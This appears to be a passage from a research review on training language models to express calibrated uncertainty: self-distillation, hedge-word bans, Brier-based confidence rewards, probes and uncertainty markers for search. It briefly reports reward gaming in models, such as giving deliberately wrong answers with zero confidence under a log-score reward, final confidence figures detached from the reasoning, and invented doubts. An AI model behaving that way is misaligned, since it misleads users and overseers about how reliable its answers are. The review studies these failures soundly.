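| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

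A teacher that can see the solution has little reason for doubt, but a student that learns to write just as confidently without seeing it can perform worse. The researchers trained the model on 800 right answers written with the full solution in view, and its score fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME24 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH-500, which is easier. When they instead trained it on 800 right answers written without the solution, it scored 51.0% and 90.9%. The first paper lacked this comparison, which shows that retraining a model on its own right answers isn't harmful in itself.

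The two sets of answers also differ in length, with one averaging about 12,000 tokens per response and the other about 2,000. In the table, providing the full solution cut uncertainty words per response by a factor of 21 and response length by a factor of seven, so uncertainty words per token fell only by a factor of three. A short response leaves out false starts, alternative methods and checks as well as hedges. It may also state a result that the model could not have derived without the solution, and a student trained on such responses learns to state results without deriving them.

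Kim and colleagues argue that self-distillation affects hedges in particular. They found that the frequency of uncertainty words changed 30 to 40 times as much as that of the average word. But the average covers the whole vocabulary, and most words are too rare for their frequency to fall by much. A common word such as "wait" would stand out even if every word's frequency had fallen by the same percentage.

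They also asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible while still giving it the solution. It wrote 31.4 uncertainty words in 3,098 tokens, or 10.1 per 1,000, much closer to the unaided rate. Students trained with this teacher did slightly better than the earlier students but still lost much of their ability. If uncertainty words alone were enough to preserve that ability, this should have helped more. Hedges added on request by a teacher that has the solution don't reflect real doubt, so they can't show the student when to stop and check.

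### Grading the student word by word

In the more common form of self-distillation, the student generates its own response and the teacher scores each token. This training lowered the distilled DeepSeek model's AIME24 score by about 40% and that of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode by 12%. Training with an outcome reward raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7% to 56.0% and made it hedge more. Qwen3-8B hedged less after training with an outcome reward but scored about the same, so it did not need all of its hedges to maintain its score.

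One problem in the paper is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns to 99. The digits in each column must sum to 9 and those in the top row to 8, which leaves 45 ways. The self-distilled model derives both conditions in its trace but then ignores the one about the top row and multiplies the ten choices for each column to get 1,000. It checks against the example in the question, but that example satisfies every condition, so the check can't reveal the mistake. The model trained with an outcome reward gets 45. It writes "wait" several times in its trace, but each time it confirms something that was already right. It was more thorough than the self-distilled model, but its written doubts didn't catch an error here.

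Self-distillation also made the DeepSeek model more certain of what to write, even as its answers got worse. The average entropy of its next-token predictions fell from 0.378 to 0.248. The missing hedges can't account for the drop, because they made up only 1.4% of the tokens in unaided responses, and leaving them out would lower the average by only about 0.01. Such a model could score well on faithful calibration, because its words and its token probabilities would both be confident. In Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, however, self-distillation left the entropy almost unchanged.

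### Penalizing the words themselves

Kim and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of hedges by penalizing them during training with an outcome reward. In the earlier example with four right answers out of sixteen, every token scores +1.73 in a right output and −0.58 in a wrong one. The researchers capped the score of every uncertainty word at −0.5. A "wait" in a right output then scores −0.5 while the words around it score +1.73, so training pushes the model towards the same answers without the word.

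The traces were shorter and the scores lower than with the ordinary reward, though the harm was smaller than under self-distillation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could still express doubt in words that weren't on the list. They call the result causal evidence that suppressing uncertainty contributes to the decline.

This experiment gives better evidence than the fine-tuning results, because no solution was visible and the model had no leaps in reasoning to imitate. But the penalized words included "check", and "wait" often introduces a check, so the penalty discouraged rechecking as well as doubt. A second run that penalized ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the decline came from disturbing the training.

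### Fewer hedges and better scores

On chemistry questions, self-distillation shortened responses, reduced hedging and raised scores faster than training with an outcome reward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of questions. The set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions or calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same types. A model that has practised a procedure hundreds of times has less need to stop and reconsider it.

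To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly produced high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shortening began to limit the scores. Scores on unseen problems were lowest after training on the fewest problems, and even after training on the full set of 14,000, the model scored lower than it had before training.

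The high training scores on a handful of problems may partly reflect memorized answers, which require neither doubt nor much reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) provides evidence consistent with this. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test where self-distillation had seemed to be another success, the gains were limited to problems seen in training. In other domains, the gains came with worse performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

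Breadth doesn't explain every result. After self-distillation on the broad mathematics set, the same Qwen model's score on AMC23 rose from 67% to 73%, with responses about half as long. AMC23 is an easier competition that wasn't in the training set. On AIME24, the model's score fell from 25% to 23%. Hedges, or the extra work that accompanies them, seem to matter more on problems that are hard for the model.

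### Whether the solution is to blame

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, found the same bias against doubt in a teacher's scores for tokens. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's. If the student gives "Wait" a 30% chance and the teacher gives it 3%, the score is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word rarer. Words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" got strongly negative scores, while words that follow easily once the solution is known got positive ones.

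The researchers then reversed this signal, capped how much it could reward any one token, and combined it with an outcome reward. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 57.4% with the outcome reward alone, 30.6% when they added the usual teacher signal, and 65.7% when they added the reversed one. Adding the reversed signal also improved on the outcome reward alone in the four other models, by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

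This is the strongest result in favour of training that protects deliberation, but the signal rewards any token that the solution makes less likely, not only expressions of doubt. It rewards words like "Let" and could reward a wrong step, which only the outcome reward would discourage. The method also needed a safeguard that switched the signal off when the teacher became too certain. Without it, training collapsed in two of the three models tested.

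Other results cast doubt on whether showing the teacher the solution causes the harm. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave the teacher the full solution, the final answer alone, or a different problem with its solution. One reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every case. An unrelated solution doesn't tell the teacher the answer, so something else can cause the damage too, perhaps the confident style of any worked solution or the training procedure itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, still attributes the harm to the kind of information the teacher gets, and rates that information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution. Kim and colleagues' results fit that ranking, since the solution without its reasoning trace did less damage than the full one.

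Some of self-distillation's gains may not come from the solution either. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the largest gains when a teacher in thinking mode trained a student that answered without a reasoning trace. Teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as or better than those that also saw the solution. The student with the largest gains learned from a model that reasons at length, so those gains are not evidence that confident, solution-guided writing helps.

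### Banning the words without loss

If written doubt were essential, preventing a model from writing it should always lower performance. Kim and colleagues made it almost impossible for distilled DeepSeek models of 14 and 32 billion parameters to produce nine uncertainty words while answering. Performance fell by around 10%, though the models still expressed some doubt in other phrases, such as "hold on" and "No, that's not quite right".

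In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned a longer list of words that also included "but", "however" and "verify", and found little or no loss of accuracy in three models trained by reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B's accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0% with 31% fewer tokens, and Qwen3-32B's went from 66.7% to 64.4% with 14% fewer. With 30 problems and five runs, accuracy differences this small are weak evidence of a real change.

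Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation from another model's traces, did much worse under the same ban, losing more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 one. These models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, but the distilled 32B model that Kim and colleagues tested also lost accuracy, so size may not explain the contrast. Distilled models may depend on "wait" as a cue to start checking, while models trained by reinforcement learning may have other ways to start.

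The model can still check its work under the ban. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ban removes needless checks and leaves the useful ones, but a single example can't establish that.

Ding and colleagues found no loss even in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 43.9% without a similar ban and 44.0% with it, and the ban reduced token use by 31%. But responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the unrestricted model used 7,410 on average on AIME24, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit before finishing. Shorter traces let more attempts finish, which could hide a loss in the quality of the reasoning. Ding and colleagues also found that wrong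 responses contained twice as many of these words as right ones, but the difficulty of the problems could explain that.

Rewriting a trace can remove doubt while keeping its steps. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the start of a trace and then let the original model continue. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in undisturbed traces, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased parts and about 8% in the continuations. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than the other six changes they tried, including adding wrong steps.

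Length again changed along with doubt, with traces 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models. The paraphrasing model wasn't trained to reason, and its style may have disrupted the original model in other ways. The paraphrase also replaced everything up to the cut, while each of the other changes altered only one step.

A more decisive experiment would fix the number of tokens and vary the doubt and the checking separately. It would compare four versions of a trace, containing only doubts, only checks, both, or neutral text. Most of the benefit would probably come from the checks, judging by the phrases that Kim and colleagues inserted and the checks that remained after Wang and colleagues' ban.

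### Doubt about a fact that is missing

These experiments mostly use problems that a model can solve by reasoning. Rechecking can't supply the date in the Serra question, so a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" might only lead the model to replace 1961 with 1966, which is no better supported.

Such a switch could even look like a success. If the model always replaced a wrong year with one of the fifteen others at random, it would pick the right one about 7% of the time, while a control group that kept its first answer would correct none of its errors. The inserted doubt would then seem to have fixed 7% of the failures, although the model had only guessed. This hardly matters for AIME problems, whose answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but it does for dates and multiple-choice questions.

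On factual questions, a better measure of success is how often an inserted doubt leads the model to answer "I don't know". In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted a warning into traces about unanswerable mathematics questions, and this alone made one model abstain far more often. But the warning described the possible problem and included an instruction on what to answer, so the result doesn't show what a bare "I'm not sure" would do. To test that, researchers could insert "I don't recall this date" into traces about dates that a model reliably gets right and dates that it makes up. If the model then abstained equally often on both kinds, the sentence would have made it more cautious without helping it separate the dates it gets right from those it makes up.

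## Rewarding accurate confidence in the final answer

Researchers can insert doubt into a trace, but a model in use has to produce its own. Training can encourage this by rewarding the model for stating an accurate confidence figure with its answer. Penalties for wrong answers only affect whether the model answers, while this reward lets it guess and report how unsure it is. For the Serra question, it could answer "1961" with 6% confidence instead of 75%.

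Such a reward might also make the steps before the answer more candid about uncertainty. Or the model might argue as confidently as before and report modest confidence only at the end.

### Why the honest figure scores best

Let z be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The Brier score is (q − z)², so lower is better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward for a right answer:

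R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer then scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, q appears only in the squared difference between q and p. The average is therefore highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

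Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.3, it scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, an average of 0.09. Stating 0.9 instead raises the score to 0.99 when the answer is right but lowers it to −0.81 when it is wrong, which brings the average down to −0.27.

A guess at the Serra date with a one-in-sixteen chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.004 if the model states its confidence honestly, and −0.47 if it states 75%. Declining to answer earns 0 if it counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence. An honest guess therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining, though here it gains almost nothing.

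Without the correctness term z, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, can cause the same problem even with the correctness term. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. At p = 0.3, an honest answer gets an average reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. In a toy task with five options, the model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. Training with the logarithmic score didn't cause this collapse on ordinary questions, so the problem doesn't always matter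 in practice.

Like penalties for wrong answers, the rule doesn't supply p. The proof also doesn't show that training will lead a model to the best figure.

### Testing the reward

Damani and colleagues applied their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to write a reasoning trace, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score, in that order, so doubts in the analysis come too late to change the answer. The reward depends on the answer, the confidence score and whether all four parts are present, but not on the content of the trace or the analysis.

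They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs placed among several irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained a second version on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models with an outcome reward alone and asked them for a confidence figure afterwards.

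| Trained on → tested on | Answers right, outcome reward → RLCR | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA → six other tests | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics → mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics → five other tests | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

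RLCR hardly changed accuracy but made confidence much more informative. A separate 7B classifier, trained to predict the outcome-trained model's errors, did about as well as RLCR on familiar questions and was better at ranking mathematics answers (0.78). RLCR was better calibrated on unfamiliar tests.

The averages for unfamiliar tests combine errors in opposite directions. The version trained on HotpotQA got 12% of SimpleQA right with a calibration error of 0.34, which must be mostly overconfidence. It got 91% of CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, right with an error of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence. Its confidence adjusted only partly to the difficulty of each new test.

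### How much the written analysis contributes

Damani and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from the written analysis. When they told the HotpotQA-trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other tests. When they asked the outcome-trained model to add an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

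Even the smaller contribution of the analysis is uncertain. Skipping the analysis made the model answer in a format it hadn't trained on. It also cut the average output on HotpotQA from 249 tokens to 113, so the analysis may have helped by giving the model more computation, regardless of what the analysis contained.

In a second test, the researchers deleted the final confidence figure from the models' written outputs and trained classifiers to predict errors from the remaining text. Small classifiers did better with RLCR outputs, which include an analysis, than with outputs from the outcome-trained model. A 7B classifier did about equally well with either, presumably because it could assess the solution without the analysis. However, an analysis can still reveal the model's confidence after the figure is deleted. One printed example ends by calling that confidence "relatively low", and a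 small classifier could learn to detect such wording without using any of the reasons in the analysis.

Better analyses may help more. The mathematics version wrote generic analyses, so the researchers fine-tuned another copy on 500 analyses in which DeepSeek-R1 went through solutions step by step. After RLCR training, this copy's AUROC on mathematics was 0.78, compared with 0.67 without the extra stage. Outside mathematics, its accuracy fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its trace but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

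### What the reward does to the trace

RLCR can affect the reasoning trace because every token in an output receives the same score. Suppose a guess has a 20% chance of being right. An output whose trace presents the guess as certain and ends with a confidence of 0.9 scores −0.45 on average, while one whose trace expresses doubt and ends with 0.2 scores 0.04. If confident traces usually lead to high stated confidence, training makes expressions of doubt more common.

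But a trace that expresses unwarranted certainty and ends with a confidence of 0.2 also receives an average reward of 0.04. Once a model has learned to give a low final confidence however certain its trace sounds, the reward no longer favours traces that express uncertainty accurately.

The printed examples include both outcomes. One question asks who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The outcome-trained model asserts that it was Laurence C. Smith and gives a confidence of 100%. The RLCR model writes in its trace that it would need to look the winner up, then names David W. Schiedek with a confidence of 25%. Both are wrong, but only the second trace gives the reader any warning. (The analysis then claims that the society's website doesn't name the winner, which the model had no way of checking.)

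In another example, the researchers removed the paragraphs needed to answer a question about an actor's nationality. The untrained base model and the RLCR model both note in their traces that the information is missing, while the outcome-trained model simply calls the actor American. This suggests that RLCR may preserve a tendency to mention missing information rather than create it, while ordinary training removes it. However, RLCR's prompt also instructs the model to discuss its uncertainty, and a few chosen examples can't show how often its traces mention missing information.

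In one mathematics example, a model argues confidently for a wrong answer but gives it a confidence of only 0.6. The model has to work out how many different films five friends saw, given that they watched 91 between them, counting repeats. All five watched five of the films together, so the model subtracts 20 and gets 71. It should also subtract eight for films that smaller groups shared, which gives 63, but it wrongly states that it has already done so. In its analysis, the model misses this mistake and instead suggests that a phrase in the question is ambiguous. Although this doubt is misplaced, it improves the score, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.36 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.81 at 0.9.

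One comparison suggests that training the earlier steps does help. Damani and colleagues took an outcome-trained model and applied a Brier reward only to the tokens of its analysis and confidence figure. The resulting model had a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was just 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, which trains the whole output. Damani and colleagues think the two models' different starting points may explain part of the gap. Steps that help a model rank its answers also don't necessarily reveal more about what it doesn't know.

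### Figures that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence figure only if the model sometimes writes it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three recent open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The training had mostly moved the model's stated confidence between a few high figures. On the harder of one pair of tests, its accuracy was 39.1% lower, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

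The problem may depend on the training questions. Damani and colleagues trained the same model on HotpotQA and reached an AUROC of 0.71 on other tests, compared with 0.62 when they used only the outcome reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence (2026)* reports similar clustering in programming, where right and wrong answers received the same few confidence scores.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If ten of the 50 are right, those ten get a target of 0.6 and the others get 0.1. This improved calibration and AUROC across five reinforcement learning methods.

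The procedure replaces the confidence figure but leaves the reasoning trace unchanged. The model learns reasoning only from correct responses, but it learns confidence figures from both correct and incorrect ones. This is a sensible way to train the figures, but it also trains the model to write a low figure, such as 0.1, after a wrong argument even when that argument sounds confident.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) try to bring the reasoning into the reward by also asking the model how confident it is that its reasoning is correct. The reward falls with the squared difference between the two confidence figures if the answer is right, and with the square of the second figure if it is wrong. On unfamiliar tests, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.17 with RL-ARC and 0.22 with RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.69 with RL-ARC and 0.66 with RLCR.

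The added terms change which confidence ratings earn the highest reward. If both terms have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the best ratings are 0.4 for the answer and 0.2 for the reasoning, so an accurate rating of 0.5 no longer earns the most. A push towards lower ratings could explain some of the improvement in calibration, though not the higher AUROC. The reward still doesn't depend on what the trace says, so the model can earn it by giving a low rating to reasoning that contains no hedge.

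### A target based on the spread of answers

A single right-or-wrong result is a crude signal because it doesn't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) replaces this signal with a target based on how much a model's answers vary.

They sample several answers to a question and convert them to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measure the spread of the embeddings with von Neumann entropy, which is 0 if all the answers are the same and about 0.69 if they are split equally between two answers with unrelated embeddings. To convert the entropy into a probability of error, they fit an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong.

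During training, the model receives a question and its earlier answer, reasons about its uncertainty, and outputs an estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong. The reward is 1 minus the distance between this estimate and the target. If the target is 0.60 and the estimate is 0.40, the reward is 0.80. Any estimate within 0.05 of the target gets the maximum reward of 0.95.

Jenane and colleagues compared the entropy target with a Brier reward on the same fixed answers, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On factual questions like those in training, calibration error was 0.07 with the entropy target and 0.16 with the Brier reward. On school mathematics, the errors were 0.03 and 0.33, respectively. AUROC was nearly the same for both methods, at 0.82 and 0.83 on factual questions and 0.67 for each on mathematics. The entropy target therefore made the overall level of confidence more accurate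 but did not improve how confidence ranked the answers.

Each question has a single confidence target, so a model that answers "1961" in most runs and "1969" in the rest should state the same confidence with either answer. If it gives the same false date every time, the spread is zero and the target confidence is high.

The reward depends only on the distance between two numbers. Jenane and colleagues expect it to implicitly encourage useful reasoning about uncertainty, but they measured only the numbers. This training can't make the reasoning that led to the answer more candid, because the answer is fixed before the training begins.

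### A target based on hidden states

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, use a probe to set the target for the model's stated confidence. Just before the model answers, the probe estimates the chance that the answer will be right. On four factual tests with Qwen3-14B, the probe's calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.08, while the calibration error of the model's stated confidence ranged from 0.18 to 0.66.

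Most users can't run a probe, so Xi and colleagues teach the model itself to state the probe's score. They sample 20 responses to each training question, replace the stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses. The model learns by imitating the edited text, without any reward.

In one example, the question is which British city was the first European City of Culture. The model suggests York, writes that it isn't completely sure, and gives a confidence of 85%. The probe's score is 0.665, so the edited response gives 66% in both the trace and the final answer. The answer is still York, but the correct answer is Glasgow.

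After this training, Qwen3-14B's calibration error on three unfamiliar factual tests fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Training on the same kind of responses with their original figures only reduced the error to 0.522, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the new figures.

Labels based on how often the model got each question right worked less well, with an error of 0.227, even though they estimated the model's accuracy more closely than the probe did. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's scores more easily because they come from information in its own hidden states. Much of the advantage of the probe's labels was on questions the model almost never got right, where it stated an average confidence of 22% with the probe's labels and 29% with the others, both far too high.

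The method has the same weaknesses as the probe. Like the mathematics probes, this probe was much worse at comparing answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65. In a multiple-choice experiment, when the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67. The trained model was also confident in these answers.

### Matching the words to the number

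Xi and colleagues' method is the only one here that checks the wording of the trace. Changing a confidence figure from 95% to 35% could leave the new figure next to "definitely true", so a second language model, Gemma 4 31B, rates how well the trace's tone fits the new figure. Only responses with the top rating enter the training set. A response fails if it sounds confident with a figure below 40% or uncertain with a figure above 80%.

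Xi and colleagues compared the result with ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final confidence figure. About a fifth of the responses also gave a confidence figure in the trace. In these responses, the two figures differed by more than 20 points 28.0% of the time with ConfTuner, compared with 0.5% in the original model and 0.1% after training on the filtered responses. In one ConfTuner response, the trace ended at about 60% and the final figure was 20%.

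This is the most direct evidence that training only the final number can separate it from the reasoning. The separation did little harm to the number, since on unfamiliar tests ConfTuner's calibration error was 0.125, close to the other method's 0.113, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.815. A reader who saw only the number could not tell that the reasoning didn't match it. RLCR might separate the two less, because its reward applies to the whole output, but nobody has made the same comparison for it here.

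The filter checks only whether tone and number agree, not whether the reasoning is sound or a doubt concerns the right step. It also rejects traces that waver between confidence and doubt or give several different figures. In Ministral 3 8B, the other model tested, only about 19% of responses with a probe score below 0.2 passed, because the model often reconsidered its confidence when it was unsure. The filter would reject a trace in which the model starts at 80%, finds a flaw and drops to 30%, even though the model is reporting its doubt honestly.

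## Rewarding doubt marked during the reasoning

A confidence figure given after an answer comes too late to change it. If a model flagged its doubt while still reasoning, a search could supply a missing date before the model settled on a guess such as 1961. Guo and colleagues described unexpressed doubt as a visibility problem. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to write a warning marker as it reasons and another to state its confidence at the end.

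The model is prompted to write the marker `<uncertain>` wherever it is unsure of a fact. It first learned to imitate example traces that used the marker, then went through reinforcement learning on factual questions. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and whether the marker appears.

### When marking pays

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

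If an answer has probability p of being right, it scores 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 on average without the marker and 3.5p with it. The marker raises the average score when 3.5p is greater than 7p − 2, so when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

A guess at the Serra date with a one-in-sixteen chance of being right would average −1.56 points without the marker and 0.22 with it. Writing the marker and declining to answer scores 0, so a marked guess is the best option. Unlike an outcome reward, this reward still scores some attempts higher than others when all of them are wrong, because attempts with the marker lose less. To discourage overuse, Guo and colleagues subtract half a point for each marker after the second, up to a total of two points.

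The size of the rewards determines how readily the model marks its answers. An earlier version, which gave 5, 1, 0 and −1 points instead of 5, 3.5, 0 and −2, put the threshold at 20%. The model then marked 61% of its wrong answers and about 16% of its right ones, compared with 76% and about 36% under the final version. The gap narrowed from 45 percentage points to 40, so the final reward made the model mark more answers but did not make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

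A model could earn most of the reward without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In one test, the trained model got 47.1% of questions right and earned an average of 1.78 points by marking some of its answers as doubtful. At the same accuracy, it would earn 1.65 by marking every answer and 2.36 by marking only the wrong ones.

### How many errors it exposes

The paper's most striking result is that silent factual errors, which are wrong answers given assertively and without the marker, fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of wrong answers. But both figures exclude other unmarked errors, and the rule for classing errors as factual was rough. In the paper's other counts, 18% to 27% of the trained model's wrong answers have no marker.

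How well the marker separates wrong answers from right ones depends on the test. These percentages follow from the paper's results for each dataset.

| Test | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 74% | 17% |
| TriviaQA | 72% | 23% |
| HotpotQA | 82% | 42% |
| Natural Questions | 67% | 42% |
| MuSiQue | 95% | 85% |

MuSiQue questions take several steps to answer, and the model got only 6.6% of them right. It marked doubt on nearly all of them, which is sensible when almost every answer is a guess, but the marker then gives little information about whether a particular answer is right. As with the error probes, pooling easy and hard tests makes the marker look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it is within a single test.

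One of the paper's examples of a silent error may not be an error. The question asks how many faults a show-jumper gets for a refusal, and the model answers four without marking any doubt. The answer key has three, but under current international rules a rider gets four for a first refusal. With this reward, the model would lose two points for confidently giving the current answer.

### More finished answers

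Average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% with the marker training. The share of responses with a completed answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%, and a response without that line can't count as correct. Among responses that had one, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after, so the overall gain isn't evidence that marking doubt helps a model reason.

Before training, the model seems to have usually given no answer after writing the marker. On each of the five tests, the share of its responses that contained the marker was close to the share that had no answer line. The two shares were 49.8% and 49.2% on MuSiQue, for example, and 23.6% and 23.0% on Natural Questions. Training replaced these abstentions with marked guesses, as the reward encourages, and some of the guesses were right.

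On some tests, the improvement can't come entirely from the model finishing more of its answers. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 19.2 points, but only 23% of responses had lacked an answer line. Finishing those responses would explain the whole gain only if more than four fifths of the new answers were right. The model may also have learned to phrase short answers in a form that the automatic grader accepts, or become better at recalling facts.

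### Any step will do

The reward checks only whether the marker appears somewhere in the response, so putting it in the first line of the response to every hard-looking question earns as much as putting it beside the doubtful fact. The trained model's first marker could come at any point in a response and did not cluster near the end. This is encouraging, but Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the marked steps were the ones that contained errors.

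The examples are mixed. In one, the model is asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. It correctly identifies Alice Paul, writes that it couldn't find her birthplace, and puts the marker there. Searching for the birthplace would be the right next step.

Another question is which country the composer of the film *Neeya 2* is from. The model names S. S. Thaman, gives his nationality as Indian, and then marks doubt about his country. But the composer was Shabir, who is from Singapore, so the mistake was the name, which the model had not marked as doubtful. A search for Thaman's nationality would only confirm the wrong answer.

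In a third example, the model correctly recalls that England won the World Cup in 1966 and describes the final. It then writes the marker and adds that it's "not clear when they last won", because they haven't won since. This reads like a doubt invented to go with the marker.

The reward also penalizes a model for expressing a doubt that it goes on to resolve. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model doesn't mark any doubt, it earns 2.9 points on average. If it writes the marker and rechecks, the check has to raise the chance of being right to at least 83% to earn as much. If the chance is 80% to begin with, marking doubt lowers the expected reward even when the check makes the answer certain to be right, because a marked right answer earns 3.5 points and an unmarked answer already averages 3.6. The marker therefore works more like a rating of the whole answer than like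 the "wait" that precedes a useful check.

### Using the marker to trigger a search

Guo and colleagues want to use the marker to decide when a system should look something up, with the help of a probe applied to the hidden states around the first marker. The probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. About 77% of all marked answers were wrong, compared with 83% of those the probe selected, so the probe improves precision modestly.

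With this arrangement, 576 of the trained model's 653 wrong answers (88.2%) went to a search, compared with 128 of the untrained model's 848 (15.1%). But by the paper's own counts, only about 499 of the 653 wrong answers contained a marker, so at least 77 must have reached the search some other way. The untrained model also used the marker unusually rarely in this comparison. In other tests in the paper, it marked between 39% and 46% of its errors.

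A probe on the untrained model's hidden states did almost as well without any marker. It caught 86% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged about 28% of right ones, compared with 88% and about 25% for the trained model's marker. The marker's advantage is that a user or program can read it in the text without access to the model's hidden states.

To test whether better triggers led to better answers, the researchers had each model answer 2,500 questions, search once if its signal triggered a search, and answer again.

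| Method | Exactly right | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Search on every question | 28.4% | 100% |
| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |
| Trained final confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |

Confidence stated at the end did slightly better than the marker and needed fewer searches. But the experiment didn't test the marker's main advantage, which is that it can bring in a fact while the model is still reasoning, because the search came after a complete first answer.

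Guo and colleagues attribute the higher scores to better control of the search. But on Natural Questions, the model trained to state its confidence searched for only 25% of questions and scored 23.2 points higher than the method with no search. If searching explained the whole gain, nearly every search would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one, even though searching on every question lowered the score on that test. Training must have improved the answers in other ways too. Running the trained models with no search and with a search on every question would show how much the triggers contributed.

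### What changes when the reward covers only the final figure

The second copy of the model learned from the same Brier-based reward as RLCR. Training lowered its average confidence from 0.87 to 0.40, close to its accuracy of 36%, and its calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of its wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo and colleagues report a test of whether rewarding a model's final stated confidence makes its reasoning more candid. They describe having a language model sort the wrong answers by the tone of the reasoning, ignoring the stated confidence, and report that confident-sounding errors fell from 92.4% to 34.9%. Both percentages are identical to the shares of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5, so they appear to be counts of stated confidence rather than tone. If so, they are not good evidence that the reasoning changed.

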